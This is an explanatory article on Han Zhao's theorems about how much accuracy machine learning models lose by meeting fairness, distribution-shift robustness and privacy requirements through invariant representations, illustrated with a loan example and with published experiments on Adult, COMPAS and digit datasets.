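# Han Zhao on trustworthy machine learning: what fairness, robustness and privacy cost in accuracy

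## What does Han Zhao mean by trustworthy machine learning?

Han Zhao is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Group. Machine learning fits a computer model to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. Besides predicting correctly, a "trustworthy" model should treat groups of people fairly, keep working when conditions change, protect private information and be open to inspection. Zhao is best known for theorems about how much accuracy a model loses by meeting some of these demands.

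Zhao studied at Tsinghua University and the University of Waterloo and completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 under Geoffrey Gordon. He joined the Illinois faculty in August 2021 and has been an Amazon Scholar since May 2022. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Han Zhao* page now lists his interests as neuro-symbolic AI (which joins neural networks to explicit, structured reasoning), trustworthy machine learning, and the post-training and alignment of large language models, meaning the further training that makes them behave as people want. In April 2024, the interests listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* still included algorithmic fairness and domain adaptation as separate items and did not include language models.

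### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which loan applicants will repay. The input X is the application, which lists income, debts and employment history. The target Y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who does not. A neural network first turns X into a list of numbers Z, called the representation, and then predicts Y from Z. In Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Unified Framework for Learning and Reasoning* (2020), g is the function that produces Z. If h is the function that predicts Y from Z, the whole model is h(g(X)).

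The bank does not want its decisions to depend on an applicant's sex, so sex is the sensitive attribute, A. The bank could delete it from the application. Zhao (2024) presents this approach as "fairness through blindness" in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a set of summer-school lectures, and then asks whether it is sufficient. It probably is not for the bank, because employment history alone, with its gaps for child-rearing, can reveal much of the deleted information.

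An invariant representation is a stricter remedy. Z must have the same distribution among men as among women:

Pr(Z | A = 0) = Pr(Z | A = 1)

Someone who sees only Z then learns nothing about the applicant's sex, so any decision rule that uses only Z approves men and women at the same rate.

Engineers usually pursue this through adversarial training. Alongside g and h, they train a second network, the adversary, to predict A from Z. They then adjust g so that h predicts repayment well and the adversary predicts sex badly, and they repeat the two steps many times. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the engineers have some evidence of invariance, but not proof, because a stronger adversary might still succeed.

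Suppose that 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women in the bank's records repaid their loans. These figures are the base rates, and the base-rate gap is 20 percentage points. A rule that approves both groups at the same rate cannot match both repayment rates, so it must make mistakes in at least one group.

Zhao measures mistakes by the joint error, the sum of the error rates in the two groups. A model that is wrong about 5 percent of men and 15 percent of women has a joint error of 20 percent. If there are nine men for every woman among the applicants, the bank's overall error rate is only 6 percent, but the joint error gives both groups the same weight. If two error rates add up to at least 20 percent, one of them must be at least 10 percent, which is why Zhao often concludes that the error is large on "at least one" group.

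Suppose the bank trains its model on city applicants and then opens branches in the countryside. The difference between the training data and the new applicants' data is called a distribution shift. Zhao's thesis defines each setting, or domain, by a distribution over inputs and a labeling function that gives the right answer for each input. The distribution changes if rural applicants have lower incomes, and the labeling function changes if people with the same incomes and debts repay more often in one place than in the other.

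The bank has repayment records for its city borrowers but only applications from the new branches. Domain adaptation uses labeled data from one setting, the source (here, the city), to make good predictions in another, the target (the new branches). Zhao (2024), in *Robust Learning under Distribution Shifts*, explains how adversarial training applies to this problem. The adversary now predicts whether an application came from the city or the countryside, and the engineers adjust the representation until the adversary cannot distinguish the two.

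### What invariance costs

In the thesis, Zhao asks how much "task utility" a model loses by using an invariant representation. Task utility is the model's performance on the job it was built for, such as predicting repayment. Other researchers had already observed a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy in experiments (Zhao cites an observation from 2009), but no one had proved that some of the loss is unavoidable, whatever the method.

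His starting point is that domain adaptation, fairness, privacy and multilingual translation can all take the form of one minimax game, a contest in which one side minimizes the quantity that the other maximizes. With d for the adversary, a simple version reads:

minimize over g and h, maximize over d: (error of h in predicting Y) − λ × (error of d in guessing A)

The adversary minimizes its own error, while the representation g is chosen to keep the first error small and make the adversary's error large. λ sets the weight on invariance. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training for accuracy, and as λ grows the bank gives up more accuracy to hide A.

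Only the meanings of A and Y change between applications. In fairness, A is sex or race. In domain adaptation, A is the domain an example came from. Engineers have labels only in the source domain, so they can measure the error on Y only there. In privacy, A is the attribute a person wants to keep hidden, and in translation it is the language of the original sentence. Invariance looked attractive in translation because a system that maps French and German sentences with the same meaning to the same Z could in principle translate both with a single decoder.

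Zhao argues that there is a fundamental tradeoff between accuracy and invariance at the game's equilibrium. He compares it to an uncertainty principle. If invariance is perfect, a classifier must make a large error on some part of the population, "even with unbounded computational resources and labeled data."

The slogan holds only under certain conditions. The fairness bound applies when the base rates differ, and the domain adaptation bound applies when the difference between the domains helps to explain the target. If men and women repaid at the same rate, this argument would give the bank no reason to expect a loss. Although the four cases share a game, Zhao does not settle them all with one theorem. The thesis derives separate lower bounds for domain adaptation, fairness and translation, and another paper covers privacy.

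Zhao's work can fairly be summarized as a set of provable tradeoffs, though that phrase does not seem to be his. He writes of an "inherent tradeoff" and, for translation, of an "impossibility theorem." Zhao and Gordon (2022) kept the comparison with an uncertainty principle in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, the journal version of the fairness result.

Zhao does not conclude that invariance is a mistake, and the first half of his thesis also contains methods for avoiding the loss of accuracy. One is to weaken the requirement. For instance, the bank can require the representation to match only between men who repaid and women who repaid, and between men who defaulted and women who defaulted.

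The other half of the thesis has nothing to do with fairness or shift. It concerns exact probabilistic reasoning: computing the probability of one thing given others, such as the chance of default given a job loss and a mortgage. In the standard graphical models, which represent variables and their dependencies as a network, exact answers are intractable in general, and practitioners settle for approximations. Zhao worked on sum-product networks, models built from layers of sums and products, in which the time for an exact answer grows only in proportion to the size of the network. (The network itself may have to be large, so the difficulty does not vanish for every problem.)

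His long-term goal was to unite the two halves in an intelligent agent, where learned representations would supply a knowledge base and an inference engine would reason over it. In 2020 he listed this unified framework under future work. He returned to the idea in one of his two 2025 grants, for a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic circuits, the family that includes sum-product networks.

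### Four requirements around accuracy

By March 2024 Zhao was presenting his field differently. In his fairness lectures, the slide that introduces trustworthy machine learning lists four aspects (fairness, robustness, differential privacy and interpretability) and gives no definition. The diagram that follows arranges the four around a center marked "Efficiency & Accuracy," and Zhao groups his projects under each.

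| Requirement | What it would mean for the bank | Projects Zhao places there |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The model still works at the rural branches | Domain-invariant representations; adaptation to gradual shifts |
| Fairness | Approvals or mistakes do not differ by sex | Fair representations; corrections to a trained model's outputs |
| Privacy | Shared data do not expose an applicant's secrets | Defenses against attribute inference; removal of chosen data from a trained model |
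| Interpretability | A loan officer can find out what lies behind a refusal | Identifying the training examples with the most influence on a model |

The group was still using the diagram in 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Zhao two awards. A university news story, *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards* (Adams, 2025), describes the same four fields and calls the diagram's center the group's motto. When asked what the two projects had in common, Zhao pointed to the group's name and said "that's precisely our research focus."

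For Zhao, trustworthiness is a list of properties that a model should have while staying accurate and efficient to run. His best-known theorems cover only part of that list. Each describes the tradeoff between accuracy and a single requirement: the representation must hide sex, or the domain, or a private attribute. A bank has to meet several requirements at once, and it can't work out from the separate bounds how much accuracy it would lose by meeting them all. Zhao's group has studied some combinations. The 2024 slides include a project on how robustness to adversarial attack affects fairness, and another on the three-way tradeoff between fairness, privacy and accuracy.

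Interpretability fits the older framework least well. A representation can be perfectly invariant and still make no sense to a person, and none of the tradeoffs in the thesis concern interpretability. The bounds also don't cover efficiency, since they hold even for a classifier with unlimited computing power.

The word "privacy" in the diagram doesn't distinguish differential privacy from protection against attribute inference. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what an organization releases. Attribute inference means guessing someone's sensitive attribute from data they shared for another purpose. A differentially private release can still allow attribute inference, because general patterns in the population may be enough for a good guess. The minimax game fits attribute inference, not differential privacy.

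Other people use the word "trustworthy" with a different emphasis. Zhao taught a course called Trustworthy Machine Learning in spring 2026. Its official description, in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS 442* listing, is mostly about security and privacy, with students learning to attack and defend learning algorithms. The listing does not attribute the description to Zhao.

### His statements on systems in use

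Zhao opens the thesis with two warnings. First, developers can rarely collect labeled data for every situation a model will encounter, so a model "may fail dramatically in practice." Second, in areas such as loans, criminal justice and hiring, if the training data contain historical bias, a model without some correction "can only exacerbate the existing discrimination."

He gives both as reasons for doing the research and cites no study for either at that point. The second is also stronger than anything he later proves. His theorems show how much accuracy is lost when a fairness requirement is imposed, but not what happens to discrimination without one. A model trained on biased decisions might reproduce the old bias without making it worse.

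The 2024 lectures have more evidence, all of it from other researchers. The main case is COMPAS, a tool that a Florida county used to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime within two years of release. Zhao describes its scores as well calibrated, in that about 70 percent of defendants who scored 0.7 went on to reoffend. Yet the news organization ProPublica found in 2016 that the tool more often mislabeled Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Both findings can be true of the same tool, so a vendor and a critic can each cite a measurement that supports them. For face recognition, Zhao cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial systems that classify faces by gender were more accurate for some groups than for others.

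In his 2025 remarks, Zhao told the university that people call deep neural networks "black boxes" because "it's difficult to understand exactly how they make decisions," particularly now that developers train and deploy ever larger models. This is a common view in the field and does not rest on his tradeoff theorems. Adams also writes in the same story that one of the funded projects directly addresses language models' weaknesses in accuracy, robust generalization and interpretability, but this is not a quotation from Zhao.

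Zhao's talks have kept to methods and proofs. No talk title on his CV, which runs to April 2024, concerns AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI. In 2020 he gave "Costs and Benefits of Invariant Representation Learning" at fourteen universities and companies. In February 2024 he presented "Fair and Optimal Prediction via Post-Processing," on correcting a model after training, in *New Faculty Highlights*, a program for early-career researchers run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He spent that autumn at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, in a program on generalization. His papers do use law as a motivation. For example, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) points to applications that fall under anti-discrimination law.

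## How much accuracy does equal treatment of groups cost?

How much accuracy a bank loses depends on what it means by "equal treatment." Demographic parity requires it to approve men and women at the same rate. Accuracy parity requires its error rate to be the same for both. Equalized odds requires it to approve the same share of men as of women both among applicants who would repay (equal true-positive rates) and among those who would default (equal false-positive rates).

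With the base rates from the earlier example, a perfect model would approve exactly the 80 percent of men and 60 percent of women who will repay. It makes no errors, so it satisfies accuracy parity and equalized odds. But its approval rates differ by 20 points, so it fails demographic parity. In 2019, Zhao and Gordon worked out how much error demographic parity forces.

### The theorem and its proof

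Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of the two groups. For any model that satisfies demographic parity:

error on group 0 + error on group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more.

The proof takes two steps. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of each group that the model approves. Within a group, the error rate can't be smaller than the distance between p and q. Suppose 80 of 100 men would repay and the bank approves 70. It has refused at least 10 men who would have repaid. It may have made more mistakes than that, because a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval cancel out in the totals.

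The other step is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q₀ and q₁ gives

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁|

Demographic parity makes the middle term zero. Each of the outer terms is at most one group's error rate, and the theorem follows.

If the bank achieves parity only approximately, the middle term survives as the remaining disparity in approval rates, and the bound becomes:

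joint error ≥ base-rate gap − remaining disparity

If a bank has a 20-point gap and still approves men 5 points more often than women, its joint error must be at least 15 percent.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for a representation Z. Processing Z cannot create a difference between the groups that Z does not already contain, so the disparity of any classifier built on Z is at most the total variation distance between the men's and women's distributions of Z. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Subtracting it from the base-rate gap gives a lower bound for every classifier built on Z.

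Because the argument uses only four rates, the bound applies to every algorithm but can be far below the error of any real model.

### The bound on census data

Zhao and Gordon applied the theory to Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from the 1994 US Census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is sex. In the data, 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women earn that much, so the joint error is at least 0.197 under demographic parity, and one group's error is at least 0.0985.

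A hypothetical classifier meets this bound exactly. It is always right, except that it labels enough high-earning men "low income" to bring the share of men predicted to have a high income down to 11.3 percent, the same as for women. The error is 19.7 percent on men and zero on women, for a joint error of 0.197. Raising the women's rate to 31.0 percent instead would give the same joint error but put all of it on women, and a common rate of about 21 percent would split it evenly. The theorem is no basis for choosing among these options, but they differ in overall error because 67.3 percent of the people in the data are men. Overall error is 13.3 percent if the men's rate is lowered and 6.4 percent if the women's rate is raised. A bank that looked only at overall error would therefore put the mistakes on women, the smaller group.

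For the experiment, Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers (of 500, 200 and 100 units) on data from 30,162 people and tested it on data from 15,060 others. An adversary with 50 hidden units predicted each person's sex from the output of the network's last hidden layer. They trained the network once without the adversary and four times with it, changing only the weight on the adversary's part of the objective. In the table, the lower bound is 0.197 minus the disparity.

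| Weight on adversary | Disparity | Lower bound on joint error | Joint error | Difference between the groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

Compared with no debiasing, the strongest penalty reduced the disparity from 0.189 to 0.028 and raised the joint error from 0.275 to 0.360. The results are consistent with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon conclude, but a proved theorem doesn't need experimental confirmation. The experiment does show that the bound isn't close to the errors of these models, since every joint error in the table is at least 0.13 above its bound.

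Most of the loss also came after most of the disparity was gone. Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed most of the disparity and added only 0.020 to the joint error. Raising it from 5 to 50 removed another 0.004 of disparity and added 0.065. The lower bound rose by just 0.004 in that last step, so the theorem can't explain the jump. More likely, the adversary's term dominated the training. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has perfect parity and a joint error of 0.423, and the strongest penalty pushed the network more than halfway there. Its error rate on women rose to about 12.4 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for predicting a low income for every woman.

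The theorem limits how low a fair model's error can go, not how much accuracy a particular model loses by becoming fair. The unmodified network already had a joint error of 0.275, and the theorem allows that a model with perfect parity could have been more accurate. Practitioners usually want to know the loss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, defines accuracy cost as the accuracy of the unconstrained model minus that of the constrained one. Deriving a minimum for this loss requires knowing the best achievable error with and without the constraint, on data where the inputs do not fully determine the answer. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) later characterized the minimum error of fair classifiers on such noisy data, as part of the work on correcting models after training.

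### When invariance makes error rates equal

Zhao and Gordon also have a positive result, about accuracy parity. They prove that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the noise, meaning the errors that remain in each group even under the best possible rule for that group
- the total variation distance between the groups' inputs (or representations)
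- the disagreement, meaning how often the best rule for one group differs from the best rule for the other

An invariant representation reduces the distance to zero. If there is also little noise and one prediction rule suits both groups, their error rates must be close.

These conditions are hard to meet when base rates differ. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, and a single rule predicts Y from Z without error in both, then the groups must have the same base rate. More generally, once Z is invariant, the noise and the disagreement add up to at least the base-rate gap. For Adult, the guaranteed limit on the difference in error rates can therefore never be lower than 0.197, but the unmodified network's error rates differed by only 0.115. The positive theorem thus guaranteed no improvement on this dataset, and the difference barely changed, ending at 0.112. Zhao and Gordon describe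 the difference as gradually decreasing, although it fell and then rose again. They attribute the slow pace to noise and to the disagreement between the best rules, which fits the results.

In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) also sought equal error rates, but trained two adversaries instead of one. One learns to predict sex among people whose true label is positive, the other among people whose true label is negative. If both fail completely, Z has the same distribution for both sexes within each true label. This is the weaker requirement from Zhao's thesis, and any classifier built on Z then satisfies equalized odds.

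The lower bound falls to zero because the method does not enforce demographic parity. Suppose 80 percent of men and 60 percent of women would repay a loan, and in both groups a model approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would default. It then approves 74 percent of men and 58 percent of women. This disparity of 16 points equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. As the model improves, the disparity approaches the full gap of 20 points, and the bound, which is the gap minus the disparity, approaches zero. The disparity never exceeds the gap, which is the disparity a perfect model would have.

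Equalized odds alone does not guarantee accuracy parity. Under equalized odds, the difference between the groups' error rates is:

base-rate gap × |false-positive rate − false-negative rate|

In the example, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10 percent, so the model is wrong about 10 percent of men and 10 percent of women. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to minimize the sum of these two rates, called the balanced error rate, instead of the ordinary error. When the sum is small, the two rates must be close to each other. This answered the open question of whether equalized odds and accuracy parity could be guaranteed together.

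In the experiments, only this method nearly equalized the error rates for men and women on Adult. The others left a difference of about 0.12. But the method's joint error rose considerably. Only 24.6 percent of the people in Adult have a high income, and the balanced error rate gives them as much weight as the other three quarters, so the network makes many more mistakes on the lower-income majority. Since the joint error rose while the difference shrank, predictions must have become worse for women, who initially had the lower error rate.

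COMPAS, the Florida data on reoffending, is more balanced, with 40.0 percent of the white defendants and 52.9 percent of the Black defendants reoffending. On this data, every fair method lost accuracy as its penalty grew, and the new method lost the least. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the new method for balanced data.

Demographic parity also limits accuracy when a model predicts a number, such as the size of a loss. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that the two groups' errors then add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their true values. This is the smallest average distance that one group's values must move to match the other group's distribution. For mean absolute error, it is at least the difference in means, so if losses average $3,000 in one group and $2,000 in the other, the errors of a model that satisfies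 demographic parity add up to at least $1,000. On data about law students, the strongest fairness penalty cut the disparity from 0.296 to 0.048 while the sum of the errors stayed at 0.069. A weaker penalty lowered the sum to 0.059. Zhao guesses that the limits the method requires on the size of the network's weights also helped the network generalize.

### If the labels are biased

All these results measure error against the labels in the data. But a label may record a past decision, such as whether a manager hired someone. That decision may reflect the manager's prejudice, so a prediction that differs from the label may be correct.

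Also in 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan raised and tested this objection in *Unlocking Fairness*. Unbiased labels are rarely available, so they simulated them. In one test, they treated the reoffending recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth and dropped records until both groups had the same reoffending rate. They then corrupted the labels in a way that depended on group membership, trained classifiers on the corrupted labels, and scored them against both the corrupted and the true labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate on the true ones, and their advantage there grew with the amount of corruption.

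The result depends on the groups having equal true base rates. When Wick and colleagues left the original difference in reoffending in place, enforcing parity lowered accuracy even against the true labels when corruption was light, and helped only when it was heavy. This fits Zhao and Gordon's theorem, in which the lower bound on true error is zero if the true base rates are equal and positive otherwise. Wick and colleagues agree that the earlier theory is sound and say that practitioners must judge which assumption fits their data.

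They also simulated selection bias, in which the training sample misrepresents the population. Two ordinary fairness methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Only a method that enforced parity on a large unlabeled sample worked. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found instead that one of the two ordinary methods, which reweights the training examples, does address selection bias but fails against label bias.

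In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) treat the labels as correct and attribute the trade-off to the inputs. In their example, an exam separates qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group. Qualified people average 4 points in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The standard deviation around each average is 1. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate passing marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. The exam then fails 2.3 percent of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7 percent in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's passing mark to 2 equalizes those figures, but it also passes 15.9 percent of that group's unqualified people and raises the group's error rate from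 6.7 to 9.1 percent.

The base rates in this example are equal, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero and the cost has a different source. Dutta and colleagues also study a different requirement, equal true-positive rates, although they say the idea extends to demographic parity. They prove that the disadvantaged group always has an "ideal" score distribution under which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, the group's unqualified members would average 0 instead of 1. But the existence of an ideal distribution is no evidence that a better exam would produce it, and several ideal distributions can fit the same data. Their advice on collecting data is more practical. A new input, such as an interview, makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to tell apart if and only if it carries information about who is qualified that the existing inputs lack.

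Zhao replied in his regression paper that such findings do not contradict his bounds, because they assume a particular kind of bias in the data and he makes no assumption about the distribution. That is correct, but it leaves open whether demographic parity causes real mistakes in practice. The theorem holds for any labels, so it gives the least possible disagreement with the records if applied to recorded labels, and the least possible number of real mistakes if applied to true ones. Suppose a bank's records show repayment rates of 80 and 60 percent for two groups, but the true rate is 75 percent in both. A model with demographic parity must then disagree with the records by at least 20 points in total, yet it might make no real mistakes. The bank can't use the theorem to find out whether it is in this situation, because that depends on how the labels were produced.

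The Adult dataset is a less clear case. A census can correctly record the income of a woman whose employer underpays her. A model that predicts a higher income for her is then inaccurate, even if she should be paid more.

### Evidence from practice

Few datasets contain both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, uses one on school performance. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when the test labels had the same bias as the training labels, but both rose together when the test labels were unbiased. The methods that had looked best on the biased test labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is only one dataset, but it supports Wick and colleagues without relying on simulated bias.

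When accuracy is measured against ordinary labels, the loss varies widely. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that halving the group disparity on the Adult dataset reduced accuracy by only 2 percent. On COMPAS, some solutions reduced the disparity by up to a third with almost no loss of accuracy, but in other cases even small improvements reduced accuracy by nearly 33 percent. Yet the base-rate gap in COMPAS, at least between Black and white defendants, is 0.129, which is smaller than Adult's. The gap sets the theoretical minimum loss, but it seems to be a poor predictor of how much accuracy a real model will lose.

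Sometimes the loss of accuracy is close to zero. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) covers education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety programs with limited places, and measures accuracy by each program's own goal. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), on property tax assessments, cites other projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. It discusses fairness mainly as equal error rates across groups. A perfect model meets that requirement, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply to it.

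## Why does the same cost appear under distribution shift and in privacy?

The fairness theorem holds because a classifier that sees only an invariant representation approves two groups at the same rate, even if their base rates differ. The groups can be men and women, city and rural applicants, or people with and without a secret, and in each case the joint error is at least the base-rate gap. Under distribution shift, the bank also lacks repayment records from the countryside, so it can't check whether its representation has matched city applicants with the right rural ones.

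### A counterexample in one dimension

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can fail, using an example where each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have the label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have the label 1. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain.

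Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no adversary can distinguish them. But the upper half of the interval has the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. Any prediction at any point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so every classifier's two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

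Engineers had a theorem that seemed to promise better. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 that, apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × (distance between the domains) + λ*

λ* is the lowest joint error that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach. Adversarial methods reduce the first two terms but do not control the third, λ*, which is harmless only if λ* stays small. In the example, λ* is 0 for the original inputs and 1 after the shift. The theorem still holds but now guarantees only that the target error is at most 1.

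Zhao and colleagues offer a bound that replaces λ* with the disagreement between the two domains' labeling functions. If both domains follow the same labeling function, this term is zero for the raw inputs. A representation can still make it positive by merging inputs that have different labels. The new term is easier to interpret than λ*, but measuring it requires target labels, which the engineers lack.

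### When label proportions differ

In the counterexample, half the examples in each domain are positive, so the base-rate gap is zero and the failure comes entirely from bad matching. The paper's lower bound covers the other source of error, a difference in label proportions:

joint error ≥ ½ × (d(Y) − d(Z))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. d(Y) is the distance between the label distributions in the two domains, and d(Z) is the distance between the representation distributions. The bound applies when d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z), even if each domain has its own representation function.

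Suppose 80 percent of city applicants and 60 percent of rural applicants would repay. Then d(Y) is about 0.19, and under perfect invariance the joint error must be at least 1.7 percent. The fairness argument gives 20 percent for the same figures, so this earlier bound is far weaker than it needed to be. Zhao and colleagues say that it is not tight, since it gives zero for their counterexample.

They also conclude that when label proportions differ, reducing the source error and the distance between representations "will only increase the target error." This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Better alignment raises the minimum joint error, but a model whose error is well above that minimum can still improve.

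Their experiment shows both effects on three collections of digit images: MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which consists of house numbers photographed from the street. The proportions of the ten digits differ between the collections. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), the standard adversarial method, learned from labeled images in one collection (the source) and unlabeled images in another (the target). In all four pairings, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory suggests this decline, but the decline alone does not show that differing label proportions caused it, because bad matching could produce it even if the proportions were equal.

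### Reweighting the source

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a paper that Zhao co-wrote, proposed a remedy. Under generalized label shift, the representation has the same distribution in both domains within each class:

Pr(Z | Y = y) is the same in source and target, for every label y

Rural and city repayers then look alike, as do rural and city defaulters, but the default rate may differ between the two areas. This is the same relaxation that led to equalized odds in the fairness work. If this condition holds, the joint error is at most twice the source error rate on the class with the higher error.

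The bank can't impose this condition directly without rural labels, but it can estimate the proportions of repayers and defaulters among rural applicants. Suppose its classifier approves 90 percent of city repayers, 10 percent of city defaulters, and 58 percent of all rural applicants. If generalized label shift holds, the rural repayment rate q satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.58, so q is 60 percent. Each city repayer then gets a weight of 60/80, or 0.75, and each city defaulter a weight of 40/20, or 2. The adversary compares the weighted city applicants with the rural ones, so alignment no longer forces the two repayment rates to agree. In practice, the method updates the weights after every pass through the data.

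The experiments covered 100 tasks made from MNIST and USPS by changing which digits appeared in each domain. Reweighting raised accuracy by an average of 6.55 percentage points over DANN and 2.25 points over CDAN, a variant whose adversary also receives the classifier's predictions. It beat DANN on all 100 tasks and CDAN on 94, and the gains grew with the difference in label proportions. On four standard benchmarks with fairly balanced classes, the gains were smaller, at 1.16 to 2.65 points over DANN and 0.07 to 1.07 over CDAN. All these figures use the best target accuracy each method reached during training. This leaves out DANN's later decline, but finding that best point requires target labels, which a real user would not have.

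A further test gives better evidence of why DANN does poorly. When Tachet des Combes and colleagues removed 70 percent of the source images from half the digit classes, DANN reached 83.24 percent accuracy. Reweighting only the adversary's objective, with the true class weights, raised this to 94.41 percent, while reweighting only the classifier's objective raised it to 84.52 percent. Most of the lost accuracy on these tasks therefore came from aligning two domains with different class proportions. The method is not guaranteed to find the true weights, and in this test its estimates came close but did not fully converge.

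Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, argue that no representation can correct label shift by itself. Transforming the inputs does not change the share of repayers in each domain, so the joint distribution of Z and Y still differs between domains. They also prove that overall invariance and invariance within each class, which some engineers had been training for together, cannot both hold when label proportions differ, unless the representation loses the information that separates the classes. If repayers match repayers and defaulters match defaulters across domains, the two pools of applicants must differ overall.

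Luo and Ren prove that matching within classes and correct weights are together sufficient to make the weighted source error equal the target error. They also call the combination necessary, but in a limited sense, since one classifier can be right everywhere without weights if the classes separate perfectly in a representation that matches within classes. Their error bound is tighter than the 2020 one when mismatch within classes dominates, and looser when label proportions are the main problem. In their experiments on Office-Home, a benchmark of about 15,000 images in four styles, matching within classes gave 64.9 percent accuracy, and adding weights raised it to 65.9 percent.

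Neither method reliably fixes the original counterexample. In that example, both labels are equally common in both domains, so the correct weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Luo and Ren's algorithm replaces the missing target labels with the model's own predictions. If training arrived at the shifted representation, those predictions would all be wrong but would appear perfectly matched. Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that examples with the same label cluster in the same region of Z in both domains. To test that assumption, the bank would have to wait for some rural loans to be repaid or to default.

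### Hiding an attribute from an adversary

In the privacy setting, a borrower might let a lender see a processed file Z but want to conceal their age. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, measure the danger by the attribute inference advantage:

advantage = |Pr(adversary guesses 1 | A = 1) − Pr(adversary guesses 1 | A = 0)|

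The advantage of a set of adversaries is the advantage of its most successful member. An adversary who guesses "over 60" for 70 percent of the people over 60 and 30 percent of everyone else has an advantage of 0.4. Accuracy would be misleading here. If 95 percent of borrowers are under 60, an adversary who always guesses "under 60" is right 95 percent of the time but has an advantage of zero.

If the adversary may use any function of Z, the largest advantage equals the total variation distance in the fairness theorem. That theorem therefore applies directly, and the joint error on the lender's task is at least the base-rate gap minus the advantage. The privacy paper derives a different version:

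joint error ≥ ½ × (d(Y) − √advantage)²

This bound has the same weakness as the domain adaptation bound. With repayment rates of 80 and 60 percent, it applies only to advantages below about 0.035, whereas the fairness bound still requires a joint error of at least 15 percent at an advantage of 0.05.

The paper's other theorem protects the borrower, and it uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with an 80 percent chance has 0.72, and a certain event has none. Let H* be the entropy of A that remains after the adversary has seen Z. Every adversary's error rate is then at least

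H* / (2 log₂(6/H*))

If half the borrowers are over 60 and Z hides age completely, H* is 1 bit and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19 percent. The actual rate would be 50 percent, so the guarantee is conservative.

The guarantee holds however much computing power the adversary has, but only if the adversary has no outside information about the borrower's true age beyond what Z contains. It does not cover someone who can link the file to a public register of birth dates. Zhao and colleagues also could not compute H* exactly for their neural networks, so they used the loss of the best adversary they had trained. That loss can only overstate H*, so the calculated guarantee may be too high if a stronger adversary exists.

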